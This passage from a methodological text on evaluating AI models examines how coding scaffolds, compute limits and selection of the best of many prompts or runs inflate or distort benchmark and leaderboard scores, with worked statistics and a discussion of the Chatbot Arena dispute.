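Zhang and colleagues also report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. The lower figure comes from the official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, which gives a margin of error of 3.6 points. The higher figure is harder to trace. Zhang and colleagues took it from a leaderboard run by Morph, a company with its own search tool for coding agents, and a chart by Quesma (2026) marks it as self-reported.

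Others have since tested the same model. *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro* (Joobandi, 2026) reports three runs by Augment Code, which makes the Auggie scaffold. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), uses Terminus-2, a scaffold that gives the model only a command line.

| Source of the score | Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale Labs | SWE-Agent | 45.9% |
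| Joobandi | Claude Code | 49.8% |
| Joobandi | Cursor | 50.2% |
| CAIS | Terminus-2 | 51.4% |
| Anthropic, as listed by CAIS | Not stated | 51.6% |
| Joobandi | Auggie | 51.8% |
| Self-reported, as listed by Quesma | Claude Code | 55.4% |

Claude Code appears twice, with scores 5.6 points apart, which is more than the 2-point spread among the three scaffolds that Augment Code ran itself. Joobandi attributes Auggie's lead to its better code search, but the lead could easily be due to chance. Two points is about 15 tasks, and if two scaffolds disagree on roughly 14% of tasks, as they did in Liu and Han's study, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 points. A bare command line did about as well as any of the commercial products.

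This weakens one of Zhang and colleagues' main arguments, that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the choice among comparable frontier models. Part of their evidence is that six leading models' scores spanned 4.9 points with the standard scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5's score varied by 9.5 points between scaffolds. With Augment Code's figure for Claude Code, that difference would be 3.9 points.

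The CAIS results for OpenAI's models are better evidence of a large effect, because one team ran the same tasks with both scaffolds. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% with Terminus-2 and 54.7% with Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. GPT-5.4 mini rose from 38.3% to 50.7%, GPT-5.4 nano rose from 37.4% to 52.1%, and the older GPT-5 gained 25 points. The gaps for mini and nano are at least four times the standard error. GPT-5.4's lead over nano shrank from 13 points with Terminus-2 to less than 3 with Codex. Brand and Denain note that developers optimise their models for some scaffolds more than others, which may explain these differences.

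### Swapping only the scaffold

Liu and Han, of Shandong University, made the most careful comparison of scaffolds so far. They ran seven models with Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line and never shortens the history. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four also attempted the other 447. Liu and Han compared the scaffolds task by task, and reran every model with the same setup to see how much the results varied.

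The table shows the differences on the larger set in percentage points, with 90% confidence intervals. A positive number means the scaffold named first did better. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 391 of the tasks with all three scaffolds.

| Model | Claude Code vs mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code vs OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent vs OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 (−4.7 to +1.1) | +2.9 (−0.3 to +6.1) | +4.7 (+1.6 to +7.8) |
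| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 (−3.7 to +1.0) | +7.9 (+4.8 to +10.9) | +9.2 (+6.1 to +12.3) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +1.6 (0.0 to +3.2) | −0.2 (−1.8 to +1.4) | −1.8 (−3.2 to −0.4) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +2.0 (+0.4 to +3.9) | +1.8 (+0.2 to +3.5) | −0.3 (−1.7 to +1.2) |

Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent are about as different as coding scaffolds get, but their average scores across the four models were only 0.2 points apart. OpenCode did clearly worse with Qwen3.8-27B, at least partly because of the cut-off replies. When Liu and Han raised the limit and reran the 73 affected tasks, OpenCode's successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. This suggests that the higher limit helped, but the increase could be chance.

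On the 45 hardest tasks, no scaffold was consistently best. OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash but trailed it with Qwen3.8-27B. The 14-point lead was the largest of 21 differences, so it probably overstates the effect. On the larger set, the same lead was less than 2 points.

Liu and Han also counted how often a task switched between solved and unsolved. On the hardest tasks, swapping the scaffold typically changed 13% of outcomes, no more than running the same scaffold again. Swapping the model changed 26%. The changes from swapping scaffolds often did not repeat. In 12 cases, exactly one of two scaffolds solved a task in each of two runs, and it was the same scaffold both times in only five.

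Other studies found similarly small differences. Vats and Golev ran two models with three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, and scores for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points. Their breakdown of failures lists slightly fewer solved tasks, which would make the largest gap 10 points. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared the model developers' own scaffolds with a neutral one, deepagents, on 80 private tasks with two attempts each. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower with Anthropic's scaffold than with deepagents, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher with OpenAI's.

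### No detected difference is not equivalence

Arjmandi's 95% interval for the difference between scaffolds runs from −10.0 to +7.5 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and from −4.4 to +6.9 for GPT-5.5. Both intervals include zero, so Arjmandi did not detect a difference. But Anthropic's scaffold could still be as much as 10 points worse or 7.5 points better than the neutral one, and Arjmandi says that the results do not establish equivalence. Vats and Golev's largest gap is similarly uncertain, with an interval from 0 to 18 points.

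To show that two scaffolds are equivalent, a researcher has to choose a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter, and rule out anything bigger. One common method is to check that the whole 90% interval for the difference lies inside the margin. This amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one for whether scaffold A is better than B by more than the margin and one for whether it is worse by more than that. In Liu and Han's table, eight of the 12 intervals lie within 5 points of zero, and the other four all involve OpenCode with a Qwen model.

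Two scaffolds can be equivalent by this test and still differ. With Claude Opus 5.5, the interval for Claude Code's lead over mini-SWE-agent runs from +0.4 to +3.9 points, which is inside the 5-point margin but excludes zero. The lead is not significant once Liu and Han correct for the number of comparisons. A difference of 2 points might not matter to a team choosing a coding tool, but it would matter to a developer trying to top a leaderboard.

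Liu and Han first set the margin at 10 points, then tightened it to 5 after running the larger set of tasks. A tighter margin is harder to meet, so the change didn't make their claim easier to support. But they chose 5 because it was about the smallest difference their data could reliably detect, not because a smaller one wouldn't matter. Readers can apply a different margin to the intervals.

The comparison with reruns doesn't prove equivalence either. If two runs disagree on 13% of tasks by chance alone, a real advantage of 2 points for one scaffold would hardly change the share of tasks with different outcomes. The comparison is more useful as a warning about single runs. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference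 that someone with only that run could have published as a scaffold effect.

### Why the studies disagree

Many of the large gaps come from comparing one team's score with another's, which mixes the effect of the scaffold with everything else the teams did differently. On SWE-bench Pro, Scale Labs got 59.1% for GPT-5.4 and 51.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 with mini-SWE-agent, while CAIS got 50.5% and 56.7%, respectively, with Terminus-2. Both scaffolds offer little more than a command line, yet the order of the models reversed, and the gaps are too large to be chance. But CAIS had also hidden the project's later history and blocked GitHub so that agents couldn't look up the real fix, and the teams may have used different reasoning settings for Claude. We therefore can't tell from these four scores alone how much of the reversal came from the scaffolds.

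An agent can score much higher if it can look up the answer. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents could use the internet, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts. Of the attempts that fetched it, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. Liu and Han threw these results out. If a comparison included such results, a scaffold could win just because it makes searching the web easier.

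An agent's score also depends on how well researchers connect its scaffold to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one model's scores varied by 27.4 points across five scaffolds. One of those scaffolds scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

Some of the rest comes from using few tasks and running them only once. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that the score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points with the same model and scaffold. Liu and Han calculate that researchers using 45 tasks would miss a real difference of 13 points about half the time. With 445 tasks, they would detect a 5-point difference four times in five.

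Budgets also differ, and scaffolds can need different amounts of time or tokens for the same work. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a limit of 8 million tokens per task with every scaffold, and warns that this may have been too little for Claude Code. In Vats and Golev's study, two scaffolds had to stop after 40 turns, while OpenCode had only a time limit. On Scale Labs' page, GPT-5's score is 23.3% in the original text but 41.8% in the current table. Scale Labs produced some results with a limit of 50 turns and a cost cap, and others with 250 turns and no cost cap, which may explain much of the increase.

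In Arjmandi's study, which scaffold scored higher depended on how timeouts were counted. The evaluation software stopped each agent after 20 minutes and tested whatever code it had written. With Claude Opus 4.8, the neutral scaffold reached the limit in 32 of 160 attempts, 11 of which still passed. Anthropic's scaffold reached it once. An early plan for the study was to count every timeout as a failure. Under that rule, the neutral scaffold would have fallen from 50.0% to about 43%, and Anthropic's would have led by almost 6 points instead of trailing by 1.25.

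An average can also hide opposite effects. Anthropic's scaffold did 9 points worse than the neutral one on Arjmandi's 61 repository tasks, but 24 points better on the 19 programming contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, so the pattern needs a new test. The 80 tasks also included all 24 on which the two developers' systems had disagreed in an earlier round, so they were not a random sample and the averages may not apply to other work.

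Newer models seem to depend less on the scaffold, at least when they are also strong. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares models' SWE-bench Verified scores under mini-SWE-agent and under their developers' own scaffolds. The developer's scaffold scored 10.9 points higher for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.8 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Pro. These scores again come from different teams, but the trend fits Liu and Han's results for Claude Opus 5.5.

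The scaffold still has a large effect on some recent models' scores. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tests agents on chains of 20 requests that build on the same code. GPT-5.6 did equally well with mini-SWE-agent and the richer OpenHands scaffold, but GLM-5.3-Flash did 29 points worse with Codex than with mini-SWE-agent. None of the richer scaffolds beat mini-SWE-agent for any of the four models, whereas CAIS found that the small GPT models did much better with Codex. A scaffold's fit with the model seems to matter more than its number of features. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) also cites earlier work in which the best design depended on the model.

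Not every result fits this pattern. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), a test of video game programming, every model in the comparison had its highest success rate with Claude Code. On Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, which tests how well agents answer questions about code, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 3 to 5 points higher with their developers' scaffolds than with mini-SWE-agent.

The evidence suggests that the scaffold changes a strong current model's score on coding tasks by a few points, as long as the model can use the scaffold properly. A gap of 15 points or more is a reason to look for a specific cause, such as cut-off replies, failed tool calls or a budget that runs out. But the top models on a leaderboard are often only a few points apart, so even the smaller effect could change their order.

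### Cost varies more than success

Scaffolds with similar success rates can have very different costs. When Liu and Han ran GLM-5.3-Flash on the hardest tasks, they paid 4.28 yuan per solved task with Claude Code and 1.36 with OpenCode. Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36. With Claude Opus 5.5, the cost per attempt differed by less than 10% across all three scaffolds.

Part of the reason is that a scaffold resends its instructions and tool descriptions to the model at every step. These take up about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. But a scaffold with shorter instructions can still use more tokens overall if it takes more steps, because each step also resends the growing history. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps with mini-SWE-agent and 104 with Claude Code, and it used the most tokens with mini-SWE-agent.

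Providers charge less for text they have recently processed and stored (cached), so costs also depend on whether the scaffold uses this discount. *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 cost about six times as much to run in Codex as in Claude Code, and a Claude Sonnet model cost nine to ten times as much. GPT-5.6 Sol cost at most 1.4 times as much in Codex. With the Claude models, over 90% of Claude Code's recorded tokens came from the cache, compared with none of Codex's.

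The most extreme figure may partly be an accounting error. Vats and Golev report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Their numbers for Qwen 3.6 Plus imply that Goose used only about 750 tokens per turn, which seems too few to include the instructions and the history. Even mini-SWE-agent starts with about 1,400 tokens on its first call. Goose reports only a total, which may leave out some tokens.

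Arjmandi made a mistake of this kind in an earlier version of the study, which counted the neutral scaffold's cached tokens twice. The double counting made the neutral scaffold appear to cost 2.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's scaffold and 1.8 times as much as OpenAI's. The corrected ratios are 1.3–1.6 and 1.2. But 58 attempts on the Anthropic account have no usage record, so the true ratio for Claude could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3, depending on which scaffold the missing spending belongs to.

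### How much memory does the agent get?

An agent's configuration also includes the limits of the computer that runs its commands. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports a test of these limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks that each have a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic kept the model, scaffold and tasks the same and tried six levels of resources, from exactly the recommended amount to no limit. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with the recommended amount.

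At the strictest setting, the system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded its memory allowance, even briefly. This and other infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of tasks. Giving tasks three times the recommended resources cut that to 2.1%, but the score rose no more than chance would explain, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway.

Above that level, the extra resources began to make the tasks easier. Between three times the recommended amount and no limit, errors fell by another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4 points because agents could install large packages or run tests that needed a lot of memory. In one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some models start by installing the standard Python packages for data analysis, and under a tight limit they run out of memory before writing any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch,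 which needs far less memory. The limit therefore helps determine which model does better. Anthropic confirmed the general effect on several of its own models, though the size of the effect varied, and has not rigorously tested other companies' models.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, five times the usual memory raised the score by 1.54 points. This fits Epoch AI's view that the environment usually matters less than the scaffold, unless the environment is broken or lets agents cheat.

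Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the system stops the task, with the two close enough together that the score is about the same at both. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the resources are known to match. In August 2026, Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set new limits for version 4.0, and gave every task eight hours. Any change to the resources now counts as a new major version, and users have to rerun their agents before they can compare scores.

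## Why do the best results shrink when they are measured again?

People who try several prompts, scaffolds or random seeds usually report the best score. That score tends to be too high and to fall when someone repeats the test with new questions, even if nothing else about the measurement changes. This effect, called the winner's curse, can occur without any mistake or dishonesty.

### Twenty equally good prompts

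Suppose a researcher tests 20 prompts on 200 items, and the model's true accuracy with every prompt is exactly 70%. The standard error of each score is 3.2 points, as in the first chapter. Each score has an 84% chance of being below 73.2%, one standard error above the true accuracy. If the prompts' errors are independent, the chance that all 20 scores are below 73.2% is 0.84²⁰, or about 3%. So the researcher will almost certainly find a prompt that seems better than the rest.

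Suppose 20 prompts each have a true accuracy of 70%, and each is tested on 200 items. Their scores will be roughly normally distributed around 70%, with a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points. The highest of 20 such scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best prompt scores about 70 + 1.87 × 3.2 = 76%. On 200 new items the same prompt averages 70%, because the luck that raised its first score doesn't carry over. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. For the same reason, the worst of the 20 prompts will usually improve when it is tested again.

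*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best score among N equally good candidates is too high on average if N is at least two and the scores have independent random errors. If F(x) is the probability that one candidate scores x or less, the probability that all N do is F(x)ᴺ, which is smaller whenever F(x) is between 0 and 1. The expected inflation is the area between the two curves, ∫ [F(x) − F(x)ᴺ] dx.

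The errors are rarely independent, because the prompts are usually tested on the same 200 items, and an easy set of items raises every score. If the errors correlate at 0.5, half of their variance is common to all the prompts and doesn't affect which one scores highest. The other half has a standard deviation of 3.2 × √0.5 = 2.3 points, so the inflation is 1.87 × 2.3 = 4.3 points instead of 6.

| Candidates | Expected maximum of that many standard normals | Inflation with independent errors | Inflation with errors correlated at 0.5 |
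|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.8 points | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.8 points | 2.7 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 6.0 points | 4.3 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.1 points | 5.7 points |

Going from 20 candidates to 100 adds only about 2 points of inflation, while using four times as many items halves the inflation. The same arithmetic applies to choosing the best layer or feature in interpretability work, or the best run. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B's scores on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs, so reporting the best of five runs would overstate its average by 5.6 points.

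Reworded versions of one prompt can be so alike that counting them as separate candidates is misleading. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) estimates that pools of 105 to 111 prompts behaved like only 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones, and that prompts written by a language model were the least varied. It also reports an inflation of 8.8 points for the best of 100 prompts on 100 items. These figures are hard to reconcile, since the standard error with 100 items is at most 5 points, and the best of 3.5 independent candidates should be inflated by less than 5 points. The effective number of prompts therefore probably shouldn't be used directly in the table above. But correcting as if all 100 prompts were independent did even worse, overshooting so far that leaving the score uncorrected would have been better.

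### When some candidates really are better

Usually some prompts are better than others, so the winner wins partly on merit. Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true accuracies, and e the standard deviation of the part of the noise that differs between candidates. If both are roughly normal, the best estimate of the winner's true accuracy is

average + s²/(s² + e²) × (winner's score − average)

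where the average is over all the candidates' scores. The fraction says how much of the winner's lead to believe. It is 0 if the candidates are all equally good and approaches 1 as the noise disappears.

Suppose the true accuracies of the 20 prompts average 70% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the errors are independent. The fraction is 9/(9 + 10.5), or 0.46. On average, the winner will score 78.2% but have a true accuracy of 73.8%. The researcher was right to choose it, since it is 3.8 points better than the average prompt, but its score is 4.4 points too high.

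A researcher can estimate s² by subtracting e² from the variance of the observed scores, though the estimate is rough with only a few candidates. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, checked the formula on instructions that small Qwen models had rewritten for themselves. They used some of the items to pick the best of four rewrites, then measured its lead again on the rest. The predicted fraction was off by 0.064 on average. It tended to be too high when a few rewrites were catastrophically bad, because those increase s without making the good ones easier to tell apart. When Hu and Tang chose the winner with only 16 items, between 1% and 51% of its lead was real, depending on the model and task.

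### Luck or the harness?

If a winning prompt scored 76% in one harness and another team got 70% with the same prompt in a different harness and on different questions, the whole drop could be due to selection or to the new harness.

Running the winner on fresh items in the original harness would show whether luck or the new harness caused the drop. If it scores about 70% there too, the 76% was mostly luck. If it stays near 76% there but scores 70% on the same fresh items in the new harness, the result depends on the harness.

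The fresh items might be harder than the original ones, so the researcher should also run some of the losing prompts on them and compare the winner's lead on the two sets rather than its score. The researcher also needs enough fresh items. A score on 200 items has a standard error of 3.2 points, which can easily hide much of a 6-point drop, while a score on 2,000 items has a standard error of about 1 point.

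Reusing the old items is a poor substitute for new ones. In the same harness at temperature zero, the winner may score exactly 76% again, but this shows only that the result is repeatable, not that it is free of luck. In a new harness, part of the luck carries over. If the errors in the two harnesses correlate at 0.5, a prompt that was 6 points lucky in the first will be about 3 points lucky in the second and score about 73%. The researcher might wrongly blame the new harness for the 3-point drop, or wrongly take the remaining lead as confirmation.

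Selection can also make a result more dependent on its harness. A prompt may have scored highest because it gets the model to put its answer exactly where the original parser searches for it. That advantage isn't due to luck, so it will persist on new items in the original harness, but it may disappear in any other.

### How inflated are the leaders' scores?

A leaderboard also picks the best of many noisy scores. The simple formula would badly overcorrect it, because most models on a leaderboard have no chance of coming first and the top ones tend to solve the same tasks. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, therefore estimate the inflation from the task results themselves. Their snapshot of SWE-bench Verified has 173 entries, each a model with its scaffold, and 500 tasks. The correction works like this:

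1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, with replacement, so that a task can appear more than once. Every entry keeps its recorded result on each task.
2. Rank the entries on this sample, and take the one that comes first.
3. Subtract its score on all 500 tasks from its score on the sample. The difference shows how much luck helped it win.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
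5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because scores on 500 tasks are less noisy than scores on 268, and subtract the result from the leader's score.

The samples contain fewer than 500 tasks because of near-ties. When two entries are equally good, one will usually have solved a few more tasks than the other by chance, and samples of 500 would give that gap too much weight. In smaller samples the noise is larger relative to the gap, so the two entries swap ranks more often, as equally good entries should.

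Two entries, both using Claude Opus 4.5, shared first place with 79.2%. The correction lowers their scores by 0.9 points to 78.3%. The formula for 173 independent and equally good entries would have lowered them by almost 5 points. Resampling methods that account for similarities between tasks from the same repository gave corrections of about 1.2 points. The two leaders each came first in about 30% of the samples, and the third-placed entry in 26%. Xu and colleagues put 13 entries in a top group whose order can't be determined from the benchmark.

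The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those gains were smaller than 0.9 points. This comparison slightly overstates the problem, because each previous record was also the best of many scores, so some of the inflation cancels when one record is subtracted from the next. But the gains were still too small to distinguish from noise. The median gain was 0.8 points, or four tasks, while the standard error of the difference is 1.7 points if two entries disagree on 14% of tasks, as two scaffolds did in Liu and Han's study.

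Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the first-place score ranged from 0.09 points on WildBench, which has 988 tasks, to 3.86 points on LiveBench's instruction-following test, which has 50. It exceeded 1 point on seven benchmarks.

Xu and colleagues tested the correction by splitting each benchmark's tasks in half, choosing the winner on one half and scoring it on the other. The winner's score differed between the halves by 2.38 points on average, and by 0.73 after the correction. In a simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where the true scores were known, the correction cut the average inflation from 1.41 points to 0.21. The typical error for a single leaderboard fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55, because the correction subtracts the average amount of luck, and a particular winner may have had more or less than that.

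The correction also covers only luck in the choice of tasks. It would not account for luck between runs, as when a team runs its agent five times and submits the best run. Single runs on SWE-bench Verified can vary by several points with the same model and scaffold, so luck between runs could easily matter more than the 0.9 points.

*The Leaderboard Lottery* found that the top-ranked model was really the best only 0% to 58% of the time in simulations based on six tasks from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The paper proposes reporting every model that could plausibly be the best, using a method that leaves out the true best model at most 5% of the time. These sets contained between 8 and 35 models. This uncertainty may matter little to someone choosing a model. If 20 models are within half a point of each other, the top-ranked one will usually not be the best, but it will be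 at most half a point worse. The uncertainty is a bigger problem for a developer who claims to have the best model in the world.

### Systems that choose their own improvements

Some systems improve themselves by proposing a change, testing it on a small set of items, and keeping it if the score goes up. They can repeat this dozens of times, so score gains that come from luck have many chances to build up.

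Keeping only the changes that seem to help biases their measured gains upward, even when only one change is tested. Suppose a change really lowers accuracy by 3 points, and the noise in the measured difference also has a standard deviation of 3 points. The system will keep this harmful change 16% of the time. When it does, the measured gain in accuracy will average 1.6 points.

In their main experiment, Hu and Tang gave a model its current instruction and four questions it had got wrong, and the model wrote four new instructions. The system kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of 16, 64 or 256 items. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 items not used for selection. The tasks were GSM8K, TREC (sorting questions by the kind of answer they need) and Banking77 (sorting bank customers' queries). They preregistered the study, with eight runs for each of four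 combinations of model and task.

With 16 items in the selection set, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on that set than on the 600 other items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On Banking77 with 16 items, the selection-set score rose by 12.5 points, but accuracy on the other items ended 0.6 points below where it started. In earlier runs, most rewrites after the first had made the instruction worse, so there were many harmful rewrites that could be accepted by chance.

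Because the system reuses its items, the current instruction keeps its lucky score, and each new candidate has to beat that score. This may protect a decent instruction from harmful changes, but it could also block a real improvement. Hu and Tang couldn't separate the two effects, but they found that stricter rules for accepting changes produced no better final instructions than keeping whatever scored higher.

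Larger selection sets made the gains the systems reported much more accurate, but didn't always lead to better instructions. On TREC, going from 16 items to 256 raised the real gain of the 1.5-billion-parameter model from 13.7 points to 24.2. On GSM8K there was no clear benefit. With GEPA, a widely used prompt optimiser, the real gain didn't grow with set size, perhaps because small sets let it try many more prompts with the same amount of computation. But after 1,000 evaluations with 16 items, GEPA's own scores showed gains of 38.8 points on TREC and 18.8 on Banking77, when the real gains were 19.2 and 1.2. This is a problem for users who rely on the optimiser's own score, but it doesn't undermine GEPA's published gains, which were measured on separate test sets.

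Testing on a small set of unused items gives a much more accurate estimate of the gain. Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 items that the system had never used for selection. This took a tenth of the resources used for the search, removed the average bias, and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still too large to confirm a gain of 2 or 3 points, which would take a few hundred items.

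*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Yang Xu, Jiefu Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more elaborate reporting protocol called SIREN. After the search has finished, the researcher freezes a shortlist of candidates, takes a new pool of items, and splits the pool in half at random ten times. In each split, the first half determines how much weight each candidate gets and the second half scores the weighted mix. The estimate is the average score over the ten splits. To get a confidence interval, the researcher reweights the items at random 2,000 times and measures how much the estimate changes. All the systems share the same item weights, which keeps comparisons between them paired.

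The test of the protocol covered mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with 11 open models and two ways of searching for prompts. The best candidate's score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, while SIREN's estimate was within 0.2 points of it. When prompts for the mathematics questions came from random search, the best candidate's score correctly indicated whether tuning had helped in only 21 of 44 cases, compared with 42 for SIREN.

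These results favor SIREN because the reference value uses SIREN's weighting rule. With the paper's settings, a candidate that scores 5 points higher than another gets only about 5% more weight. SIREN therefore estimates roughly the average score of the shortlist, and a researcher who plans to use the best candidate should expect a higher score than that. Another method in the same experiment picks a single winner on one half of the items, scores it on the other half, and averages over ten splits. This removes the luck from the winner's score but keeps its real advantage over the average candidate. The method's estimates were only 0.7 to 0.9 points below the best candidate's raw score, so luck probably accounts for less than a point of the gap between that raw score and SIREN's estimate. The rest comes from comparing a winner with an average.

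SIREN's soft weighting has a statistical advantage over picking a single winner. When candidates are nearly tied, a tiny change in the data can switch the winner, and the usual confidence intervals become unreliable. In simulations, 95% intervals contained the true value only 89.8% of the time with a single winner, and 93.7% to 96.0% of the time with soft weights. Repeated splits that each pick a single winner still seem to be a better fit for someone who will use one prompt.

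### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by people's votes. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better answer. Scores are scaled so that a model 11 points ahead of another should win 51.6% of the votes between them, and one 100 points ahead should win 64%.

Singh and colleagues found that developers could test many unreleased variants on the leaderboard and publish only one score. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard. They asked anonymous models who had trained them, and traced 27 private variants to Meta in early 2025, just before it released Llama 4, ten to Google and seven to Amazon. They found none from academic groups. The conference version of their paper, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, adds that the developer with 27 variants made one model public, which ranked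 second.

To show that the practice raises scores, they submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. They also simulated a developer who tests 20 variants of differing quality, and found that the best score was about 50 points above the average. In an earlier version of the paper, they put the boost at around 100 points.

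LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes most of this. It says that any developer may test variants under a policy published in March 2024, that the two copies' confidence intervals overlap, and that Singh and colleagues chose the spread of quality in their simulation arbitrarily. In LMArena's own simulation, the best of 50 variants scored about 11 points too high after 3,000 votes each, an inflation that shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note that also takes LMArena's side, adds that Singh and colleagues' simulation did not separate luck from real differences between variants, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

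The two sides' figures for how much luck inflates the best score are close after one correction. Singh and colleagues calculate that a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of 6.3 points, and that the best of 50 identical variants would be inflated by 17.7 points. But their approximation, √(2 ln N), is too high for 50 candidates. The expected maximum of 50 standard normals is 2.25, not 2.80, so the inflation should be about 14 points, not far from LMArena's figure of 11.

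The much bigger figures depend on real differences between the variants. Singh and colleagues calculate a "bias" of about 56 points for 50 variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20. With the correct maximum, the winner would score about 47 points above the average variant. By the shrinkage formula, 43 of those points would be real and only 4 would be luck, which is less than with identical variants. The winner's score is therefore less inflated when the variants differ more. LMArena is right that the 43 points aren't an error in the score.

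A developer with 50 variants still has an advantage, because it can pick the one that Arena's voters like best, while a developer who submits one model has to guess. What Arena's voters like may also not be what other users need. The Llama 4 model that Meta put on the leaderboard was customised to appeal to human raters. The leaderboard's organisers said that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025), and they added the publicly available version separately. More votes for the customised version would have made its score more precise without showing how the public version would score.

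How quickly the inflation shrinks depends on whether the old votes stay in the score. If they do, adding 2,000 new votes to the original 3,000 would reduce an 11-point inflation to about 7 points. If the score uses only votes cast after the developer chose which variant to release, the inflation disappears immediately. In its response, LMArena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes, if its developer had tested more than ten variants at the same time. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, calls the score of any model tested before release preliminary until it has "enough fresh votes", but doesn't give a number. Developers can still test many variants and get the results privately, so readers can't tell how many candidates a published model beat.

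An 11-point inflation is worth fewer than two extra wins in 100 votes, which hardly matters to someone choosing a chatbot but could matter for first place. Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing 0.003% of the votes was enough to change the top model, although they deliberately looked for the most influential votes. The 17-point gap between Singh and colleagues' two identical copies is only about one standard error, so LMArena is right to call it noise. But a developer who can hide the lower score benefits from noise, and in this case would have gained four places.

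### Small studies and unreported choices

A study with few items can exaggerate a result even if the researchers test only one idea. Suppose a new method truly raises accuracy by 2 points, and researchers compare it with the old one on 200 items, with a standard error of 2.4 points for the difference, as in the paired example in the first chapter. The measured gain will be statistically significant only if it is above 4.7 points, which happens about 13% of the time. This probability is the study's *power* to detect a 2-point gain. If researchers publish only significant results, the gains they report will average 5.9 points, almost three times the real one.

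A second team that repeats this study has the same 13% chance of finding a significant gain, so it will probably report that the method failed to replicate, even though the method works. The researchers would need about 2,300 items to detect a 2-point gain 80% of the time.

Low power can also produce false alarms about harm. Hu and Tang's early runs suggested that selection on 16 items lowered accuracy on Banking77, but those runs had only three seeds, and the loss was not significant (p = 0.20). In the preregistered study, with eight new seeds, half the runs lost accuracy.

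In small samples, the choice of statistical test can determine the conclusion. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines 40 comparisons between models on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. In seven of them, the models were within 2 points of each other, and six of those seven differences were not significant under any of four standard tests. For the seventh, on HellaSwag, one version of McNemar's test gave p = 0.049 and another gave p = 0.054, so someone who chose the test after seeing both results could have reported the difference as either significant or not significant.

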